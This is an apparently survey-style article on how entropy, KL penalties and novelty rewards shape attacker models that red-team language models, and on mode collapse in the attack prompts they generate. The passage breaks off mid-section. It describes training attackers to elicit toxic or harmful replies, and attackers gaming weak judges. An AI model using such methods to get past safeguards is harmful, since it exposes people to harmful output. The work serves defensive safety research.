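# Information-theoretic objectives in adversarial training against jailbreaks

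## Jailbreaks, adversarial training and the measures of information used

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that draws a harmful response from a model despite this training. In adversarial training, one of the main defences, developers collect jailbreaks, train the model to refuse them, and attack it again to see whether the training worked. The choice of attacks limits this defence, because a model that refuses a hundred versions of one trick may still comply with a different trick. Researchers have therefore used entropy, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and mutual information from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, to widen the range of attacks and to control what the model learns from them.

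### The training loop

*SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, divides a jailbreak into two steps: someone writes a prompt, and a classifier then checks the response against the harmful goal. The language model under attack is called the target model. The classifier is called the judge, and in recent work it is usually a language model too. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that draw a response the judge classifies as harmful, and it depends on how many tries the attacker gets. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained three attackers that succeeded on 58 to 81 per cent of the 26 harmful test requests at the first attempt, and on all of them within eight attempts.

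Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write adversarial training as a min-max problem, in a version they trace to Mazeika and colleagues' HarmBench paper of 2024. Take a harmful request $x$, a harmful response $y$ and a safe response $\tilde{y}$, and let $p_\theta$ be the probability that the target model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to a response. The inner problem is to find the worst jailbreak:

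$$\hat{x}^{*}=\arg\max_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{B}(x,y)}\log p_\theta(y\mid\hat{x})$$

The outer problem is to adjust the parameters in response:

$$\min_\theta\Big\{-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log p_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid\hat{x}^{*})+\log\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid\hat{x}^{*})\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big\}$$

The bracketed part makes the safe response more likely and the harmful one less likely when the model reads the jailbreak. The last term keeps the ordinary answers to harmless requests likely. The set $\mathcal{B}$ contains every prompt the attack method can reach. This choice of set matters a great deal because the objective does not cover jailbreaks outside it, so any robustness to them has to come from generalisation.

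Nobody solves the inner problem exactly, and even approximate searches take a lot of computation. Some attacks append a string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and refine it by numerical search. In others, a person or a second language model rewrites the whole request. Fu and Wang study a shortcut that perturbs the vectors the target model uses to represent prompts, instead of searching for prompts themselves. Training an attacker model, a language model that writes prompts to make the target respond harmfully, can also reduce the work. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* that prompt-by-prompt optimisation starts again with each new request, whereas a trained attacker can produce new prompts with little computation.

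Once there is an attacker model, the defensive half of the loop, called safety fine-tuning, is simple. Lee and colleagues sampled 1,024 prompts from an attacker, instructed the target model (Google's small Gemma-2b-it) to refuse each one, and then trained the target to make those refusals more likely. They used low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Other researchers repeat the cycle. In each of twelve rounds, for example, Tava updated the attacker twice and then the target once.

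A target that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, also needs to be tested. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, mixed harmless requests into the target's training and rewarded helpful answers to them. They tested compliance on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where over-refusal is most likely. Tava also trained on harmless examples, and refusals rose by at most two out of 56 harmless prompts, but this was an easier test because the prompts were everyday instructions.

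### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a random variable $X$ is a measure of how spread out its distribution is:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. Suppose an attacker model uses four families of attack equally often. Its entropy over families is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. If it instead uses one family for 97 per cent of its prompts and each of the others for 1 per cent, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of families, which is four in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. A simple count would give four in both cases, because the attacker can still produce every family.

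KL divergence measures how far one distribution $p$ departs from another, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order. The divergence of the lopsided attacker from the even one is about 1.76 bits, while that of the even attacker from the lopsided one is about 2.99 bits. The second figure is larger because the even attacker often uses families that the lopsided one almost never uses.

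Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

Let $X$ be the attack family, with the four families again used equally often, and let $Y$ be whether the attack succeeds. If family A always succeeds and the others always fail, the family determines the outcome, and the mutual information is about 0.81 bits. If every family succeeds a quarter of the time, the overall success rate is the same but the mutual information is zero. The sum that defines mutual information is easy to compute by hand for four families, but it has far too many terms for whole prompts and responses, so researchers have to use estimators.

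These quantities enter training in three places: the attacker's objective, a penalty on the defending system, and the weight given to each training example. For the attacker, Lee and colleagues give the standard objective,

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{judge's score}\big]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the attacker's parameters, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the attacker before training and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual reason for the penalty is to keep the prompts close to natural language. It also has a bearing on diversity, because the definition of KL divergence splits it in two:

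$$-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})=\lambda H(p_\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big]$$

The KL penalty combines a bonus for entropy with a reward for text to which the original model assigns high probability. It therefore already encourages the attacker to vary its output to some extent, depending on $\lambda$.

Tava (2026) describes the common token-by-token estimate of the KL divergence in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. For each generated token, let $\delta$ be the logarithm of the ratio of the base model's probability to the current model's. The penalty is $e^{\delta}-\delta-1$, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal, and its average over tokens drawn from the current model equals the KL divergence. Tava gave this penalty a weight of only 0.005, and the attackers still became less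 diverse.

Bullwinkel and colleagues include the same kind of penalty when they update the target model, to limit how far it drifts from its original behaviour while it learns to refuse. An average over attacks weights them all equally, but a developer may prefer to give more weight to those that still succeed. Distributionally robust optimisation formalises this idea by minimising the worst average loss over all reweightings of the training data within a set distance, which can be measured by KL divergence. Entropy is also used outside training. *MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) detects jailbreaks at run time by comparing the entropy of the model's attention on a prompt with that on harmless sentences of similar structure.

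### How researchers measure the diversity of attacks

An attacker trained only to succeed tends towards mode collapse, repeating a few near-identical prompts. Researchers need a measure of diversity to detect this or to reward varied prompts, and the measures in use capture different things.

Token entropy comes straight from the attacker model. At each position in a prompt the model gives every possible next token a probability, and token entropy is the entropy of that distribution, usually averaged over positions. Summed along the prompt, and averaged over prompts, these values equal the entropy of the distribution over whole prompts. That total includes more than strategy. If every prompt $X$ belongs to one family $Z$, then

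$$H(X)=H(Z)+H(X\mid Z)$$

so the entropy of prompts is the entropy of families plus the entropy of wording within a family. An attacker that knows one family and 1,024 equally likely paraphrases of it has 10 bits of entropy, all from wording. An attacker with four equally likely families and one fixed wording for each has 2 bits, all from strategy. The second would teach a target model more, yet an entropy bonus favours the first. Bullwinkel and colleagues met a practical version of the problem: they tried two recent techniques for preventing entropy collapse, and neither resolved the loss of diversity in the attacks.

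Self-BLEU measures how much wording the prompts in a set share. It adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the word sequences a text shares with reference texts, by using the other prompts in the set as the references. Published values are hard to compare because definitions vary. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) counts single words and subtracts the result from one, so a higher score means more diversity. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) averages over sequences of one to five words, and a lower score means more diversity. Under either definition, swapping in synonyms improves the score without changing the attack strategy.

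Mean cosine distance is meant to capture differences between prompts beyond their wording. An encoder model turns each prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and the distance between two prompts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Averaging over all pairs gives the spread of the set. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, object that spread among embeddings does not guarantee a variety of attack styles or kinds of harm, so they label each attack by style and risk category instead. Part of the difficulty is that embeddings also depend on topic, so one template applied to twenty harmful topics can produce widely spread embeddings. Tava avoids this by comparing only attacks written for the same request.

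Even with that precaution, the measure can miss a large difference in strategy. Two of Tava's three attackers finished with the same mean distance, 0.143, down from 0.221 and 0.235 before training, so by this measure they were equally narrow. An automatic labeller sorted their successful attacks into seven families. At the end of one run, a single family made up 79 per cent of the successes; in the other, the largest family had 32 per cent and three more had between 17 and 30 per cent each. Tava's entropies are equivalent to about two equally common families over the last few updates of the first run, and roughly three and a half to four and a half throughout the second. The comparison is rough, because the distances come from test prompts and the family shares from successful training attacks, and the labeller relies on the same encoder as the distance measure.

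Length distorts embedding distance as well. Before training, the shortest third of Tava's prompt pairs had a mean distance of 0.24 to 0.26, and the longest third about 0.20. During training, two of the three attackers roughly doubled the length of their prompts. At the last checkpoint, the attackers kept 60 to 64 per cent of their original spread without adjusting for length, and 67 to 72 per cent when Tava compared pairs of similar length. Longer text therefore probably accounts for some of the apparent loss of diversity.

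The remaining approach is to group similar prompts and count the groups. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) generate 1,024 prompts, keep the successful ones and cluster their embeddings with a similarity threshold of 0.7. An attacker trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time, but its successes fell into only three clusters on average. The count is easy to understand and makes mode collapse obvious, but it also depends on the success rate, because there cannot be more clusters than successful attacks. Jailbreak-R1, another attacker in the comparison, succeeded with only 7.4 per cent of its prompts, or about 75, and scored 75 clusters. Nearly every success was its own cluster, so the count could not have been much higher even if the successful prompts had been more varied.

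The measured share of near-duplicates also depends on the similarity threshold. Tava counted pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 as near-duplicates and found that their share rose from under 5 per cent to between 13 and 21 per cent. Paraphrases of one template can fall below that threshold and be counted as distinct attacks. A lower threshold would catch more of them but could also group different strategies that share vocabulary.

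### The cross-attack test

The purpose of diversity is to make the target model safer, and a cross-attack test checks whether it does. Researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the target model on each method's attacks, then attack every copy with every method and record the success rates. If a training set is good, attacks on the copy trained on it rarely succeed, even when they come from methods not used to train it. Lee and colleagues ran such a comparison with six methods, and Kwon and colleagues named the procedure.

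A low success rate in the grid can mean that the fine-tuning was broad or that the incoming attack was narrow. In Kwon and colleagues' grid, the PPO attacker's success rate fell from 91.7 to 0.03 per cent once the target had trained on another method's prompts. This is a modest achievement, because the target had only three clusters to block. High success rates are more informative because they reveal attacks that the training set did not cover.

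Kwon and colleagues added the same public collections of harmful prompts to every safety fine-tuning set, but their main comparison has no target trained on those collections alone. The grid therefore cannot separate the effect of the collections from that of the generated attacks. In Lee and colleagues' version, the attackers also do not retrain against the fine-tuned target, so the test measures resistance to existing attacks. An attacker that adapts to the new target could do better than the grid suggests.

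## Attackers trained on reward alone (2022–2023)

In February 2022, a team at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, trained one of the first widely cited attacker models. It asked questions meant to make a chatbot reply offensively, rather than to get past its refusals. The attacker's main reward was a judge's score for the chatbot's reply, and a KL penalty was the only term in the objective that discouraged repetition. Jailbreak researchers later adopted the same design, and their attackers also collapsed to producing similar prompts (mode collapse).

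### Reinforcement learning against a chatbot

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, as both attacker and target. A handwritten prompt made the target copy act as a chatbot. The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. It estimated the probability $q$ that each reply was offensive.

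Before training the attacker, the researchers asked it to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and collected 500,000 different questions. Of these, 18,444 (3.7 per cent) drew offensive replies. They then fine-tuned the attacker on the successful questions and trained it further by reinforcement learning, using advantage actor-critic. This algorithm raises the probability of prompts that receive more reward than a learned prediction and lowers the probability of those that receive less.

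The reward was $-\log(1-q)$, which has no upper limit. It is 0.69 when $q$ is 0.5 and 4.6 when $q$ is 0.99. An output without a question mark earned −3. Training weighted the KL penalty by $\alpha$ and the reinforcement learning loss by $1-\alpha$, so a lower $\alpha$ let the attacker move further from its starting point. Perez and colleagues tried three values of $\alpha$ and compared the results with questions written by people. In their version of Self-BLEU, a higher score means more overlap between questions.

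| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences (%) | Entropy of three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7 | 42.3 | 70.5 | 9.20 |
| Fine-tuned on successes | 8.7 | 49.8 | 61.6 | 8.94 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 8.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 | 7.63 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3 | 84.4 | 23.3 | 6.81 |
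| People | 11.7 | 48.5 | 69.1 | 9.25 |

At α = 0.4 the attacker roughly matched the human writers in both success and overlap. Lowering α to 0.3 tripled its success rate but made its questions far more alike. If the entropies are in nats, the effective number of three-word sequences fell from about 7,500 to about 900. At α = 0.3, 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker mostly generated versions of one question, what someone would do if nobody could see them, which the untrained model also generated occasionally.

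Some narrowing is harmless, because an attacker should stop asking questions that never work. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, separates this harmless narrowing from collapse by computing entropy over successful outputs only. Perez and colleagues measured diversity over all questions, and more than 96 per cent of the untrained attacker's questions had failed, so the table mixes the two effects. But dropping failures can hardly explain the "invisible" questions, because the untrained attacker's successes also included questions about theft, embarrassing moments and favourite things, and most of that range disappeared.

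The success rates also depend heavily on the judge, which rewarded the attacker and scored the final results. It classified about 85 per cent of test utterances correctly, and an attacker trained against it could have learned to exploit its mistakes.

### An early diversity term

Sixteen months later, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, added a direct reward for diversity. They mainly studied red-teaming, or testing a model by attacking it, when no suitable judge exists yet. They sampled a target model's outputs, obtained labels for them, trained a judge on the labels and then trained an attacker against that judge with PPO. The attacker's reward combined the judge's confidence that the output was harmful with the cosine distances between the target model's embeddings of the prompts in each training batch.

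In a first experiment, Casper and colleagues attacked GPT-2-xl, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, using an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers. Unprompted, the model produced toxic text less than 1 per cent of the time. Prompts from two separately trained attackers raised this to 31 per cent on average. When the researchers removed the diversity term, the attacker produced prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the responses were toxic.

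This collapse was worse than the one at DeepMind, where the repeated question did succeed. It suggests that diversity can help an attacker find any successful prompts at all, as well as cover more of them. However, the evidence is thin, and the diversity term produced little variety. All five example prompts from one of the two runs open with the same word. This may be partly because the term compares prompts only within a batch, so an attacker can earn the same bonus again by repeating a moderately varied batch.

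A second experiment showed that the attacker could also exploit a poor judge. Casper and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to make false statements, and first used a judge trained on an existing collection of true and false claims. The attacker learned to write toxic nonsense that this judge reliably classified as false. The researchers got better results with a judge trained on 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements, which people had labelled as true, false or neither. Even then, the attacker kept writing about American politics, often mentioning Obama, Russia and the two main parties.

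### The objective and its optimum

The training objective for these attackers does not reward diversity. Let $r(x)$ be the average score that the judge gives to the target's responses to prompt $x$. Without a KL penalty, the attacker maximises only the expected value of $r(x)$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the best solution is to produce only the highest-scoring prompt. Better exploration would not change this, because any probability given to a lower-scoring prompt reduces the average. If several prompts tie for the highest score, the attacker gets the same expected score whether it uses all of them or just one.

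The standard objective with the KL penalty, its weight now written as $\beta$, is $J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Its optimum has a simple form:

$$p^{*}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of $p^{*}$ and rearranging gives

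$$r(x)=\beta\log p^{*}(x)-\beta\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+\beta\log Z$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and leaves

$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^{*})$$

The first term does not depend on the attacker. The second is zero when $p=p^{*}$ and negative otherwise, so $p^{*}$ is the only optimum.

Suppose the reference model uses three families of attack equally often, with average rewards of 1.0 (family A), 0.9 (family B) and 0.2 (family C). The optimal attacker then depends on $\beta$ as follows.

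| β | Family A (%) | Family B (%) | Family C (%) | Effective number of families | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33 | 33 | 33 | 3.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 42 | 38 | 19 | 2.85 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 73 | 27 | 0.02 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 99.995 | 0.005 | about 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The entropy bonus inside the KL penalty accounts for this pattern. The reference model gives the three families equal probability, so the rest of the penalty is constant and the attacker maximises reward plus $\beta$ times entropy. Using all three families equally instead of family A alone lowers expected reward by 0.3 and adds $\log 3$, or about 1.1 nats, of entropy. The extra entropy adds 1.1 to the objective at $\beta = 1$, more than the 0.3 lost, but only 0.11 at $\beta = 0.1$.

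*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every output the reference model can produce. This is mathematically correct, but the probability can be too small to matter in practice. At β = 0.1, family C accounts for only about one prompt in 4,000.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. The ratio between two prompts at the optimum is

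$$\frac{p^{*}(a)}{p^{*}(b)}=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

so a small difference in reward becomes an exponentially large difference in probability when $\beta$ is low. The formula also shows a limit to what the penalty can do for rare attacks. If two families earn the same reward but the reference model uses one nine times as often, the optimal attacker does too, whatever the value of $\beta$. On this view, collapse is often the correct solution to the objective.

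The DeepMind results are compatible with this argument. Leaving aside the rescaling of rewards during training, α = 0.3 corresponds to a $\beta$ of $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43, and the reward could be large by comparison. If one question always drew replies with $q$ = 0.99 and another always drew replies with $q$ = 0.5, the optimum would multiply the first question's probability by about 9,000 relative to the second. A value of $\beta$ is therefore only meaningful relative to the scale of the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the choice is also delicate, because maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and the KL penalty only opposes it. At DeepMind, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.35 raised Self-BLEU from 51.8 to 79.3.

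### Why attackers can collapse further than the optimum

Training may also leave an attacker narrower than $p^{*}$. One cause is that the attacker learns from prompts it has generated itself. Consider a simplified attacker with one adjustable score for each family, where a higher score means a higher probability. The average reinforcement learning update to the score of family $i$ is proportional to

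$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the family's current share of prompts, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward over all prompts. Suppose families A and B always succeed and make up 20 and 10 per cent of prompts, while everything else fails. The average reward is 0.3, so the score of A rises by 0.14 units and that of B by 0.07. Family A gains more only because the attacker already uses it more, and its larger share brings larger gains in the next update.

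*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a model of this kind without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The most common successful family ends up with all the probability, even though the others earn the same reward. The paper studies problems with checkable answers rather than jailbreaks. A strong enough KL penalty would counteract the effect, but with a weak one, an early lead that arose by chance can still grow.

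Small batches make such accidents more likely. Perez and colleagues used an effective batch size of 16. A family that makes up 1 per cent of an attacker's prompts is absent from about 85 per cent of batches that size, and the attacker learns nothing from those batches about how well the family works. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, add that neither the judge's reward nor the KL penalty encourages an attacker to try new prompts. An attacker's sampling can remain random even as it repeats a few prompts it has already used.

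A low $\beta$ causes a further problem when the network cannot represent $p^{*}$ exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training then moves towards the achievable distributions that succeed most often, which tend to concentrate on very few outputs. A rough calculation shows that a small gain in success can outweigh a large loss of diversity. Narrowing from seven equally common families to one adds $\log 7$, or about 1.95 nats, to the KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.005$, the weight Tava used, this lowers the objective by just under 0.01. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a gain of one percentage point in the success rate would be enough to offset it.

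Sparse rewards make this problem worse when the target is well defended. If one prompt in a thousand succeeds, fewer than 2 per cent of batches of 16 contain a success. Training may reinforce the first successful family of prompts many times before the attacker finds another. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers tend to stay with vulnerabilities that are easy to find and rarely reach those where reward is hard to obtain.

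Perez and colleagues reduced this problem by first fine-tuning the attacker on successful questions, which more than doubled its success rate before reinforcement learning began. The judge's graded scores also let the attacker learn from questions that narrowly failed. But the fine-tuned attacker was also the reference model for the KL penalty, and its questions already overlapped more than they had before fine-tuning. The penalty therefore kept the attacker close to a distribution that had lost some diversity.

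The published results do not show how much of the collapse came from the objective and how much from the training process. This matters because a better training method could bring an attacker closer to $p^{*}$, but if $p^{*}$ is itself narrow, researchers also have to raise $\beta$ or change the reward. Hong and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ made attacks much less effective, and they suggest this is because the attacker has to stay close to a reference model that may be bad at red-teaming.

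### What the defender misses

An adversary needs only one working attack, while a defender has to block every attack that others might use, an asymmetry that Perez and colleagues noted in 2022. Mode collapse therefore hardly matters to the adversary, but it limits the defender, because safety fine-tuning can only draw on the attacks that the attacker model finds.

In the three-family example, a defender who samples 1,024 prompts from the optimal attacker at β = 0.1 gets about 750 from family A and 275 from family B. The chance of getting even one from family C is about 22 per cent, so the defender's training set probably contains no example of it. The attacker rarely samples family C because it succeeds only a fifth of the time. But if the reward is the probability of success and each attempt is independent, an outsider who tries family C eight times has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding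 at least once.

Collapse can also make a defended model look safer than it is, as in Kwon and colleagues' grid, where the target had only three clusters of PPO attacks to block. Training on a collapsed set might also teach the target to react to superficial features. For example, a model fine-tuned on the "invisible" questions could learn to refuse harmless questions about invisibility and remain just as offensive on other subjects. Perez and colleagues did not test this, because they did not retrain the chatbot on the attacks. They suggested training the attacker and the target together, so that each round would find and fix new failures. Later experiments found that attackers can lose diversity this way too.

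## Entropy bonuses and novelty rewards for attackers (2024)

In February 2024, Hong and colleagues added two incentives to the reward-only objective. An entropy bonus keeps the attacker's output random, and novelty rewards encourage prompts unlike those it has already generated. They called the method curiosity-driven red-teaming, after a reinforcement learning technique that gives extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Other groups have since adjusted these rewards or found other ways to produce variety. Their attackers generate more varied prompts, but most of this work does not include retraining a target model to see whether the variety makes it safer.

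### The curiosity objective

The attacker reads an input $z$, such as a list of three ordinary instructions, and writes a prompt $x$ that continues it. The target model responds with $y$, and the judge gives the response a score $R(y)$ between 0 and 1. If $\pi$ is the attacker and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the attacker before training, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x\mid z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid z)}-\lambda_E\log\pi(x\mid z)+\lambda_B B_{\mathrm{BLEU}}(x)+\lambda_C B_{\cos}(x)\Big]$$

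The first two terms are the judge's reward and the KL penalty. The third is the entropy bonus. The quantity $-\log\pi(x\mid z)$ is large for prompts that the attacker rarely generates, and its average is the entropy of the attacker's output. The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus with weight $\beta$, so the two add up. Without the novelty rewards, the optimal attacker would be

$$\pi^{*}(x\mid z)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid z)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\,e^{r(x)/(\beta+\lambda_E)}$$

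where $r(x)$ is again the average score of the responses to $x$.

Hong and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 and $\lambda_E$ to 0.01, which makes the exponent on the reference model 1/11. If two prompts earn the same reward but one is nine times as likely under the reference model, the KL penalty alone preserves that ratio, while adding the entropy bonus reduces it to about 1.2 to one. The bonus therefore helps rare prompts that work as well as common ones. It does little to offset differences in reward, because at these settings a prompt that scores 0.1 higher than another still becomes almost 9,000 times as likely, other things being equal.

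The smaller exponent also gives the reference model's probabilities less weight, which weakens the pull towards natural language. In the experiments with instructions, Hong and colleagues penalized gibberish, which they detected with a separate classifier.

Their main argument against relying on entropy is that it takes no account of the past. An attacker that chooses evenly among 1,000 prompts has an entropy of about 10 bits at every update, even if it has already used each prompt a hundred times. The novelty rewards compare each prompt with the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all prompts generated so far in training:

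$$B_{\mathrm{BLEU}}(x)=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{n}\mathrm{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal{X}}(x,n),\qquad B_{\cos}(x)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{X}}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)$$

The first reward penalises word sequences shared with earlier prompts, averaging over $K$ sequence lengths $n$. The second penalises similarity to earlier prompts in the embeddings produced by the encoder $\phi$. Hong and colleagues gave each reward a weight of 1.0, which puts them on roughly the same scale as the judge's score, so an attacker can lose about as much by copying an old prompt as it gains by getting a harmful response.

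### What the curiosity experiments found

The attacker in every experiment was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, trained with PPO. The targets were a GPT-2 model that continued film reviews, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Dolly-v2-7B, a larger instruction-following model from Databricks. The judge detected toxic language. None of the three targets had much refusal training to overcome, so the experiments test the diversity of attacks more directly than jailbreaking.

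On the film review task, the curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic responses as a reward-only attacker, but with more varied prompts. On the instruction task, it drew more toxic responses and its prompts were again more varied. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration also improves the success rate on the instruction task because effective prompts are harder to find there.

They also tested a diversity term based on work by Casper and colleagues. In this implementation, the term rewarded varied responses from the target instead of varied prompts. The attacker learned to get varied responses without varying its prompts much. Eight of its nine published example prompts against Dolly are essentially the same question, to which the model happened to give different answers.

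In ablations on the film-review task, the entropy bonus alone slightly raised embedding diversity and the share of toxic responses, but did not change diversity measured by Self-BLEU. Adding the Self-BLEU reward improved both measures of diversity, and all three terms of the objective together gave the highest diversity at a similar success rate. Raising $\lambda_E$ to 1.0 made the attacks much less effective. Even when trained at a sampling temperature of 2.0, a reward-only attacker was less diverse than the curiosity-driven one at 0.7.

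These comparisons somewhat favour the new method, because the novelty rewards encourage the same two properties that the diversity metrics measure. An attacker could do well on both by rewording one strategy and applying it to different topics.

Hong and colleagues then attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained to avoid toxic output, and found 196 prompts whose responses the judge classified as toxic. Meta had reported a toxicity rate of zero on a standard set of prompts. But the published examples look like misclassifications. The judge gave a toxicity score of 94 per cent to a response explaining that a language model cannot become a doctor, and 51 per cent to one denying that college football is a real sport.

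In a pilot study, 16 people wrote 100 prompts for the same model, and none drew a response that scored above 50 per cent. This sample is too small to support Hong and colleagues' interpretation that automated attackers find failures that people miss. If the attacker generated 40,000 prompts, as in the other instruction experiments, its success rate was about 0.5 per cent. At that rate, 100 prompts would produce no successes about 61 per cent of the time. The researchers also did not retrain any of the targets, so their work provides no evidence about defence.

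### Entropy, surprise and novelty

The term $-\log\pi(x\mid z)$ can also be read as a measure of surprise, since it is highest for the outputs the current model was least likely to produce. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses such a bonus to train models on mathematics problems and contrasts it with an entropy bonus. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The entropy is 0.33 nats whichever token it samples, but the surprise is 0.11 nats for the likely token and 2.30 for the unlikely one. An entropy bonus therefore adds the same reward for either token, while a surprise bonus gives a confident mistake less reward than an unlikely one.

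The two are closer than this contrast implies. The average surprise is exactly the entropy, and for a single choice among fixed options, rewarding surprise changes the probabilities on average just as maximising entropy directly does. Hong and colleagues' entropy bonus is itself computed as the surprise of each sampled prompt. A larger difference comes from the way in which Dai and colleagues limit their bonus. They use the surprise per token, $B$, and replace the reward $r$ with

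$$\tilde r=r+\omega_t\min\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\,\alpha B\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ caps it at a fraction of the original reward, and $\omega_t$ reduces it over the course of training. If an attacker used this formula with a judge's score between 0 and 1, a surprising prompt that failed completely would earn nothing extra. With an uncapped bonus, random text can earn reward without ever succeeding.

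The capped bonus would also counteract the advantage that common attack families have in reward-only training. In the earlier example, families A and B make up 20 and 10 per cent of prompts. Their surprise values are therefore 1.61 and 2.30 nats, so each success from family B can earn more.

Dai and colleagues tested the surprise bonus on a model with four billion parameters. Its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 48.2 per cent with ordinary training and 50.6 per cent with the bonus. When they kept the weight $\omega_t$ constant instead of reducing it, accuracy stayed at 48.2 per cent. These results compare the surprise bonus only with no bonus, so they do not show that it beats an entropy bonus. The study also did not train an attacker.

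Like entropy, surprise depends only on the current model. If an attacker uses a prompt constantly and then abandons it, the prompt becomes surprising again and the bonus rewards the attacker for returning to it. A novelty reward that keeps a full history avoids this problem, but the history is only useful if the comparison can tell strategies apart. Dai and colleagues first tried to reward rare responses by sorting their embeddings into cells and counting how often the model visited each cell. Most responses fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts could not guide exploration. Embeddings of attacks could fail in a similar way, although these long mathematical solutions may be harder to distinguish than short prompts.

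### Harmfulness as a constraint

In *DiveR-CT*, first released in May 2024, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) kept most of the curiosity objective but changed the role of the judge. They argue that an attack that scores 0.96 is hardly more useful to a defender than one that scores 0.83. An attacker that maximises the score gives up variety for small gains, and may also learn the judge's quirks. They therefore train the attacker to maximise diversity while keeping the judge's average score above a threshold $\tau$.

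To solve this problem, they turn the constraint back into a term of the objective, with a weight that changes during training. Let $D(x)$ stand for the KL penalty, entropy bonus and novelty rewards together. Leaving out a similar constraint on gibberish, the problem becomes

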